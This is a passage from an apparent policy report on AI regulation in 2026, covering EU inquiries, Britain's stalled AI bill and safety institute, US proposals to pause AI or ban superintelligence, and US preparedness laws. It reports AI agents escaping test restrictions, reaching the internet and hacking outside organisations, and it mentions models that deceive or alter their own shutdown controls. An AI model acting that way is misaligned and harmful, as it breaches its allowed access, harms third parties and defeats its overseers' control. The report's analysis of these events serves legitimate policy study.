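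The escaped agents were the office's first hard case. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. It asked how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a duty to report cannot cover incidents that the developers' own monitoring misses.

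Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) noted in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU will have strong powers over finished products but weak ones over the experiments in which the worst known accidents have happened. California's much milder law does at least require large developers to submit regular summaries of the dangers from models they use internally.

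Bloomberg also reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, though perhaps not until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information. A fine on an American developer could provoke Washington, so these cases will test both what the law allows and whether the Commission is willing to use its powers.

### Britain's bill and its institute

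Unlike the EU, Britain set up an AI safety body before promising a law. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023, gave it £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers could create the body inside a department without a new law. Sunak said at the time that Britain should not rush to regulate. The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the institute and also promised a law.

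| | The bill | The institute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sunak declines to hurry | Founded |
| July 2024 | The King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, promises one | Labour keeps it |
| Early 2025 | Ministers postpone a narrow bill | Renamed the AI Security Institute |
| Mid-2025 | Ministers plan a "comprehensive" bill that includes copyright | Testing continues |
| May 2026 | The King's Speech omits AI regulation | Testing continues |
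| October 2026 | Ministers consider additions to a cybersecurity bill | Resumes tests of American models after the US had blocked access |
| November 2026 | Ministers put international agreement first | Shares in a £500 million package |

In 2024 the British government promised, in a single line, to seek legislation "to place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The Conservative peer Lord Holmes, in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, complained that neither a draft bill due by the end of 2024 nor a consultation announced for late 2025 had appeared. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, none of the 37 bills the government announced in May 2026 would regulate AI, and one would let companies test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

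The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives around $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies roughly $80 million a year. The autumn 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Much of the £500 million will go to cyber defence, so it should not be counted as the institute's budget.

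The institute was easy to set up, as the theories predict for a preparedness measure, but it has not faded, even after changes of governing party and prime minister. It has more supporters than most such bodies because developers get free expert testing, the security services learn what AI developments to expect, and ministers gain standing abroad.

### The reasons for delay

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so the decision to introduce an AI bill rested largely with ministers. They chose not to, so opponents have not had to defeat one. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much companies influenced that decision, because Britain's lobbying register covers only consultant lobbyists and does not record spending.

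Ministers have cited growth more consistently than any other reason. The government hopes to make Britain Europe's leading destination for AI investment. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the government has concentrated on the economic benefits while also taking important steps on national security. The transcript of an earlier hearing, the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), lists Kanishka Narayan, who answered for the government on AI regulation, as "Minister for AI Opportunities".

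Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported that ministers put off the narrow bill after Trump returned to office in January 2025, to stay in line with his administration and avoid discouraging investors. The bill would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for testing, a modest demand because the leading developers were already doing so voluntarily.

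The copyright dispute made a modest AI bill difficult to pass. The government had proposed to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney objected, and the House of Lords voted to make AI companies disclose their use of protected material. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, planned to deal with copyright in a broader AI bill in the next session. A bill limited to safety tests would have affected only a handful of developers. Kyle's plan exposed the safety rules to a largely unrelated dispute between the AI and creative industries.

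### Pressure for a law in 2026

In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 88 per cent of people said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a serious risk. The question, like those in the sponsors' polls on SB 1047, included no drawbacks. Lord Holmes argued for a cross-sector AI law in the Lords in June (Hansard, 2026), but the government did not take his advice.

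The incidents of that summer had more effect. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, AI still seemed peripheral to his plans, according to commentary collected in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. In IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, Narayan said that ministers would consider binding rules if voluntary testing stopped working. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

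In a speech on 12 October, Narayan offered to add AI provisions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the Lords. They would cover loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as hospitals and power companies. That would be a serious weakness, because a hospital can report an attack but rarely knows whose model was used.

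Two parliamentary committees wanted much more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in September for an AI law, an oversight body and a legal basis for the institute. The government's reply of 20 November committed to none of them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. A House of Commons committee covering business and technology called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. The regulator it proposed could demand independent checks, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. These powers would go beyond the EU's because they would apply during development.

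The Commons committee tried to use the growth argument in favour of regulation. It calculated from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that small firms would adopt AI faster if they trusted it. The claim about trust is plausible for products that businesses buy but weaker for frontier safety rules, because a shop choosing accounting software is unlikely to ask whether the developer tests if its AI could help someone make biological weapons.

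Burnham answered the calls for a law on 30 November. Days earlier, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said AI tools had enabled it. He told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will agree at their November 2027 summit. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI beneficial and away from malicious users. But he wanted international principles before a British AI bill and set no date for the bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He conceded that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before the summit.

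His order of events has a practical basis, because British law has limited power over models trained in California, but that order also lets other governments delay Britain's law. The United States belongs to the G20, and Trump had said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Did the institute prepare the way for law or take its place?

The institute has done some of the preparation that Callander's theory calls for. It taught officials how to test frontier models before they had to write rules about them, and the bill that ministers postponed in 2025 would have made its tests compulsory. Its warnings also reached the top of government. Burnham said it had briefed him on the growing risks. He asked it to publish the letter and gave it the job of drafting technical standards for the G20.

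But voluntary access has also given ministers an answer to calls for a law. Narayan has said that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. A minister who can say this has less need of a statute, and some reason to fear that one would damage relations with the companies. The EU had no testing body of comparable standing and wrote its duties into law first. The comparison is only suggestive, because the EU began work on its Act two years before Britain's institute existed and has long been more willing to regulate technology.

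The weakness of relying on consent became clear in 2026, when the Trump administration blocked foreign testing bodies from examining new American models. AISI could resume testing only when the administration allowed it. A British law might not have prevented this, since a developer under American orders would have had to break one country's law or the other's. But it could have barred the sale of an untested model in Britain, which would have given the company and the administration a reason to settle.

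So far the institute has mostly taken the place of law. Since 2024, ministers have had a majority, public support and a narrow proposal to develop, but they have put their effort into testing instead. That could change quickly if the Lords add duties on developers to the cybersecurity bill, because the institute already has staff who could judge whether companies were complying.

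## Proposals to pause AI development or ban superintelligence

Nearly every measure described so far would let developers keep building more capable models while they published plans, accepted audits or, at most, obeyed a temporary order. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a bill to pause work on advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Under Olson's theory, such a halt is the least likely measure to pass. But Sanders and Casar proposed it just as several heads of frontier developers were publicly asking for a slower pace.

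### What the proposals would forbid

In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The laboratories did not pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Superintelligence ban*, an online encyclopedia article, cites press reports that the signers included Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. People with such different views could sign partly because the statement didn't say who would enforce the ban or how anyone would recognise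 a superintelligence.

A bill has to settle those questions. The table compares the statement with two bills. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the first, the Sanders–Casar bill. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the second five days later. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, outlined his plan from a summary Khanna had given CNBC.

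| | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human Control Over AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | Introduced 23 September 2026 | Announced 28 September 2026 |
| Permanent ban | None | Superintelligence | None |
| Temporary ban | Superintelligence | Training or altering any model above 10^25 operations, and deploying unreleased ones | Models that recursively improve themselves, or change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls |
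| When the temporary ban ends | Scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has made safety rules | Federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity |
| Rules afterwards | None specified | Federal approval before deployment | Licences for training and deployment, with auditors inside each laboratory |
| Penalties | None | Up to 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system |

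Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that the best existing models already qualified. Their press release introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains". This sets a higher bar but doesn't specify whether a model must outperform an average person or an expert. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, a capability nobody can test directly.

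The pause would probably matter sooner than the permanent ban. Its threshold of 10^25 operations is the one the EU uses for systemic risk. During the pause, developers could not fine-tune a covered model, so on a literal reading they could not retrain a released model to close a security hole. When Congress underfunds a regulator, the regulated companies usually benefit, but here a staff shortage would prolong the pause.

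The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Deception is already a practical concern, and California's SB 53 requires developers to report some cases of it, so this clause could reach models that nobody would call superintelligent.

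Khanna's plan would ban recursive self-improvement, a process that a regulator could in principle observe without having to measure intelligence. It is hard to define where that process begins, because developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. An agency would have to decide how much of that work a human must do. Khanna said he drew on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests frontier models, rather than on requests from AI executives.

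In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Inspectors can detect a building site far more easily than a training run, and a construction ban would also appeal to people who worry about electricity bills. However, companies could still train the next model in existing data centres. British lawmakers have also proposed a ban on superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

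### How the summer of 2026 changed the debate

The bills followed several incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages while they worked around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's system attacked Hugging Face and got into four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and Meta that one of its models had hacked another company. In late September, Australia's prime minister said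 an OpenAI agent had hacked the website of the country's public health insurer in June and reached non-public files, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

These break-ins did far less damage than the catastrophes that safety laws are meant to prevent, but they gave legislators actual incidents to discuss. Earlier debates over SB 1047 had been largely about forecasts. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

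AI company employees added to the pressure. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Several current and former employees of the two companies also spoke out. Later that month, current employees of AI companies, including one who worked on safety at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, signed a statement supporting the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their views carry some weight because they could lose their jobs in a pause, but they are unlikely to be typical of staff at their companies.

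On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed that progress should slow. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

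AI executives had taken similar positions before. In January Hassabis had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and in February Amodei had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. A developer that slows alone loses customers to its rivals, but it may lose very little if everyone else slows too. The executives can therefore sincerely want a common rule and still race each other until they get one. Their calls committed them to little, because each could wait for the others.

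President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He called the claim that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. On 22 September he told the United Nations that America would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had just ordered officials to replace "artificial" with "super" in government documents, so he may have been praising AI in general rather than the systems that Sanders wanted to ban.

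A week later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of its commitments limits how quickly a company may train a more capable model, the subject of Amodei's essay.

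Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones, and that it had delayed training its next model (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, the training delay was at least six weeks, and Amodei wanted Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He presented his proposals as a minimum and opposed broad preemption of state laws (thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold (Phillips, *Call Me A Radical*, 2026).

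Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants AI development to stop completely and finds Anthropic's 14-day wait almost meaningless. He supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of recursive self-improvement and the most dangerous systems, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the wait, because they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Both objections are reasons to prefer a legal rule to a voluntary one, though Tech Trenches suspects that Anthropic's calls for regulation are partly marketing.

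### Many statements, several bills and no federal law

The events of 2026 changed what people said about limiting AI much more than they changed what developers were required to do. By December, several chief executives had called for limits in front of legislators, investors and the UN Security Council, and Anthropic had imposed a small limit on itself.

Legislators also introduced or announced several new bills. The milder ones attracted sponsors from both parties, as the FRONTIER Act had. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents. Hawley and Blumenthal revived their proposal for a federal testing programme, which would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. The programme would also examine ways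 to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation, according to the bill text on congress.wiki.

The Sanders–Casar bill remained in committee in early December. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, is hostile to it. Unfinished bills lapse when the Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda "on day 1". But Democrats will lack the votes to override a veto, and many of them have not endorsed a ban. Some safety campaigners are also reluctant. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for drawing attention to the danger but asked for "a more measured approach".

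Congress had passed no binding law on the pace of AI development. Executive Order 14409 ruled out requiring a license before a model's release. In California, Governor Newsom had just signed a law on independent oversight of AI companies when he ordered officials to speed up its implementation, but that law does not slow the training of AI models.

A proposed ban can affect other measures even if it doesn't pass. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait looks moderate next to a 20-year prison sentence, and a legislator who votes for audits can present them as a compromise. The proposal can also give opponents an extreme example to cite against every safety bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) interpreted it mainly as a sign that Sanders believes many people want much more aggressive policy. No one has yet shown that the proposal made a milder bill easier or harder to pass.

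### What a pause would give up

The case against a pause rests on the benefits of AI that people would miss in the meantime. Amodei accepts much of this case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that he began as a biologist and moved into AI because he expected it to become the best way to speed up the search for treatments.

AI has already produced some medical and scientific benefits. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A trial published in 2025 tested rentosertib, a drug designed with AI, in 71 patients with a fatal lung disease. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20, though the trial was small and short. Neither result came from a frontier model, and AlphaFold's training used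 far less computing than 10^25 operations, so the proposed pause would not have applied to it. Casar likewise said that his bill would not stop all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

The largest medical benefits of AI are still forecasts. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Suppose that such AI would end diseases that kill 10 million people a year, so that a one-year pause would lead to 10 million more deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small. The case for a pause therefore depends on whether researchers would use the year to make AI safer, because a pause that only delayed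 the same risks by a year would lead to those deaths without making extinction less likely.

Evidence on productivity is firmer than the Commons committee's £400 billion and CCIA's $600 billion, which are projections, but it is narrower. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at one company and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent. A pause on new models would mostly sacrifice the projected gains, because businesses could still use the models already on sale.

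Figures for AI spending are easy to misread. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. He cautioned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Much of the equipment is also imported, and the investment benefits the country only if the data centres eventually produce something worth more than they cost to build.

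Households have a stake in a pause through their savings. About 62 per cent of American adults owned shares in 2025, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, according to Gallup, and seven technology companies made up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500 index late that year. If a pause cut the price of those seven by 30 per cent and other shares held steady, a pension invested in the index would lose about 10 per cent. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and index funds had to buy its shares at the end of the month, when MSCI, a major index provider, added them. The current value of a saver's fund rests on investors' forecasts of AI profits. Investors also seemed untroubled by a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the company announced its six-week postponement, though the index funds' purchases make the rise hard to interpret.

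The military argument has no comparable figures. Trump told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that America leads China "by a lot". A large lead would suggest that America could pause briefly and stay ahead, but an open-ended pause could use up any lead. Sanders answers that the two governments should negotiate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons, and his bill would make an international ban American policy. However, a training run in an ordinary-looking data centre is much easier to hide than missiles, which inspectors could count, so opponents doubt that China would keep such an agreement. Supporters reply that neither country gains from winning a race to build something it can't control.

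### How a government can hold back without being lobbied

An industry can influence a government without lobbying if jobs, savings and tax revenue depend on it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how in *The Market as Prison* (1982). Private companies decide where to invest. If a government adopts a rule that makes investment less profitable, some companies build less or build elsewhere, unemployment rises, and voters blame the government. Officials can foresee this, so they drop the rule even if no company lobbies against it.

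Trump used this reasoning in his September post on AI. He called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, and complained that Google wanted to build a huge plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Similar concerns figured in Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and in Britain's postponement of its bill.

Lobbying and economic dependence usually push politicians in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate. In September 2026, however, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI asked for a slower pace and President Trump refused, so the executives' public requests can't explain his decision. Sanders thought Trump was "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown", which is an opponent's guess but fits Trump's own words. Lobbying may still have influenced him, because investors, chipmakers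 and other companies may have pressed him in private, and a chief executive can call for slower progress in an essay while his company's lobbyists oppose particular bills.

Governments that depend on AI companies' investment can still restrict them. The EU imposed obligations on American developers whose investments mattered less to European governments. An international agreement would also weaken companies' threats to build elsewhere, since moving to Finland wouldn't help them if Finland had the same rule. But officials act on a rule's expected economic effects, and companies can shape those expectations by publishing forecasts. A government that appears to decide against regulation on its own may therefore be relying on the industry's forecasts.

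### Polls on slower progress and on benefits

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry with China, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Unlike the sponsors' polls on SB 1047, the question included a drawback of regulation. But "rules" could mean anything from a password policy to a licence, and people who care only about their personal data could choose the same answer as those who fear extinction.

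The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines people who want proof first with people who want a permanent ban, so it supports the statement better than it supports the Sanders–Casar bill. Campaigners behind a "Pro-Human" declaration of March 2026 also cited a finding that Americans prefer human control to speed by eight to one. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeated the finding without giving the sample or the question, so it adds little evidence.

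A Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 found that only 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, though 44 per cent expected a positive effect on medical care and 21 per cent on the economy. Medical benefits are therefore probably the most persuasive argument opponents of a pause can offer the public, while claims about economic growth may impress politicians more than voters.

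All three surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and none mentioned anything respondents might personally have to give up. A question that mentioned a smaller pension or a later cancer drug would be a much harder test of support for a pause. Some worries about AI also have little to do with superintelligence. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago, 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Sanders says that in November voters "in every part of this country" responded well to candidates who opposed AI's advance. But Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the main complaints in that month's local votes on data centres were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

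### Waiting for a disaster

Some people who think a pause is impossible today expect a disaster to make it possible. A disaster would draw nearly everyone's attention to AI at once, and politicians who now fear the industry would start to fear voters. Solender observes that Congress most often cooperates across parties in a crisis, and lists the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns it passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

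American drug law offers a closer precedent. Senator Estes Kefauver had struggled for years to pass a stricter law when, in the summer of 1962, Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Congress unanimously passed his existing bill that autumn, though only part of it addressed the disaster. Its main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs worked, while the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe.

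Lists of laws passed after crises omit the crises that produced no legislation. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, 54 senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers. Despite intense public outrage, the bill fell six votes short of overcoming a filibuster, which was enough to stop it. The AI incidents of 2026 have had a similar result so far. Congress had passed nothing in response more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. People who expect a disaster to lead to legislation would have to say that these incidents did too little damage.

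That reply shows the main weakness of relying on a disaster. The event has to be bad enough to overcome the veto points but mild enough to leave a working government and a technology that people can still control. Advocates of a ban fear an accident that would leave nobody alive to pass one. Even a survivable attack might not lead to a pause, because investigators may be unable to tell whose model the attackers used, or the government may blame a foreign power and build AI faster in response. By then the industry would also be larger and the economy more dependent on it. A legislature in a hurry would probably use whatever draft was available, as Congress did in 1962, so the details of bills with no chance of passing today could matter a good deal.

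## US preparedness measures: defence-bill provisions, risk assessments and a testing centre

A government can prepare for an AI disaster without slowing any developer down. Congress has ordered two such measures in its annual defence bill, the NDAA. The bill that President Biden signed in December 2022 required a study of global catastrophes and plans for getting people through them. The one that President Trump signed in December 2025 created a Pentagon committee on future AI. Between the two bills, the executive branch founded CAISI, which tests frontier models, without legislation. None of the three measures seems to have met organised opposition at the start, so they are a fair test of whether a government carries out unopposed measures.

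### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. Republican John Cornyn and Democrat Maggie Hassan joined them. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved the bill that August by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. The committee's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), mentions no opponents. It lists the abuse of AI among possible dangers, along with pandemics, asteroids and volcanic eruptions. It also includes the Congressional Budget Office's finding that the bill placed no mandates on private companies, so no company had a reason to pay for a campaign against it.

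Congress weakened the bill somewhat before it became law. The committee's version gave the President 90 days to set up an interagency committee, with his own representative as co-chair. It also required a separate report on whether the government could keep working through each kind of catastrophe, and required the resulting disaster strategy to be made public. The text printed in the Congressional Record (2022) that October, as an amendment to the defence bill, replaced the interagency committee with an "assessment". The final law, in the U.S. Code, drops the requirement to publish the strategy. It has the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the work, but gives the department no new authority beyond coordination.

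| What the law orders | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A report to Congress on global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| An annex to each federal emergency plan, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs | None |
| A national exercise to test the strategy | One year after the annex |
| A report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise |
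| Recommendations to Congress for further action and powers | None |

Only the first duty has a fixed calendar deadline. The deadline for the exercise depends on the annex, and the deadline for the second report depends on the exercise, so neither takes effect if the department never writes the annex.

The annexes could be useful in an AI disaster even though the law doesn't mention AI. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, possibly including power, water, transport and hospitals. They must also assume that state governments have largely stopped working and that the armed forces are too busy to help. A very severe cyberattack by a person or an AI system could produce those conditions.

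### RAND's assessment and the plans that should have followed

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the first report from a research centre run for the department by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, says the report was published at about the end of October 2024. It was due to Congress ten months earlier, though the department may have sent Congress a copy before publishing it.

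Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They quantified the risk from some natural hazards, estimating the yearly chance of a volcanic supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000 (about 0.2 per cent over 30 years), but gave no such figure for AI. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because there was little evidence or rigorous modelling. They wrote that AI might make nuclear war or pandemics more likely, or might itself disrupt critical infrastructure or leave humans without power over their own affairs.

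Their options for preventing an AI catastrophe included pausing development until safety protocols existed, which goes further than most American AI bills. But they called response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because nobody knew what form a disaster would take. They also advised governments to write plans once a risk assessment had adequate evidence. Taken literally, this would postpone planning for AI until the evidence improves, although they also told planners to adapt to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

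No annex or exercise under the Act appears to have become public. This is only weak evidence that the department did nothing, because the law lets it keep the strategy private and, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, the government does not release the results of its national-level exercises. The summary also mentions a 2020 audit which found that FEMA had no formal way of tracking the lessons of its exercises. Homeland Security has since set up a programme to track them.

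The Act also lost its main advocate when Portman retired from the Senate eleven days after it became law, and Peters will leave in January 2027. The next assessment is not due until December 2033. An assessment every ten years may be often enough for volcanic risks, but the AI chapter in the 2024 report already predates all the agent break-ins of 2026.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

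Section 1535 of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Negotiators settled the final text in early December 2025, drawing on section 235 of the House bill and section 1626 of the Senate bill for the provision. An earlier version of the bill defined AGI, but the final one does not (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*).

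Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped shape both the House and Senate versions of the provision. This is plausible, because the group lobbies on AI and the provision had no visible opponent, but the claim comes from the group's own list of successes. In the same list, the group says it helped a neighbouring provision, section 1533, survive the final negotiations. Those negotiations are private, so outsiders can't easily check what any group contributed.

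The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, the committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess what rival countries are doing, and write a policy for adopting such systems and limiting their risks. It must also consider how commanders could override an AI system they were using.

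The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. Three months later, there was no public sign that it existed or had met, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce anything, so the committee may have been meeting without public notice. The committee only has to produce one report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027, and it closes at the end of 2027.

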